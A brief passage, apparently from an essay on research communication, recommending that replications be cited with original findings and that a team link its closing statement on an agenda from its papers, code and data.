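The statement also has to reach the people who need it. Von Hippel recommends that authors cite replications alongside the original findings, and that search engines make replications easier to find. A team can similarly link to its closing statement from the agenda's papers, code and data, where a newcomer will probably look first.
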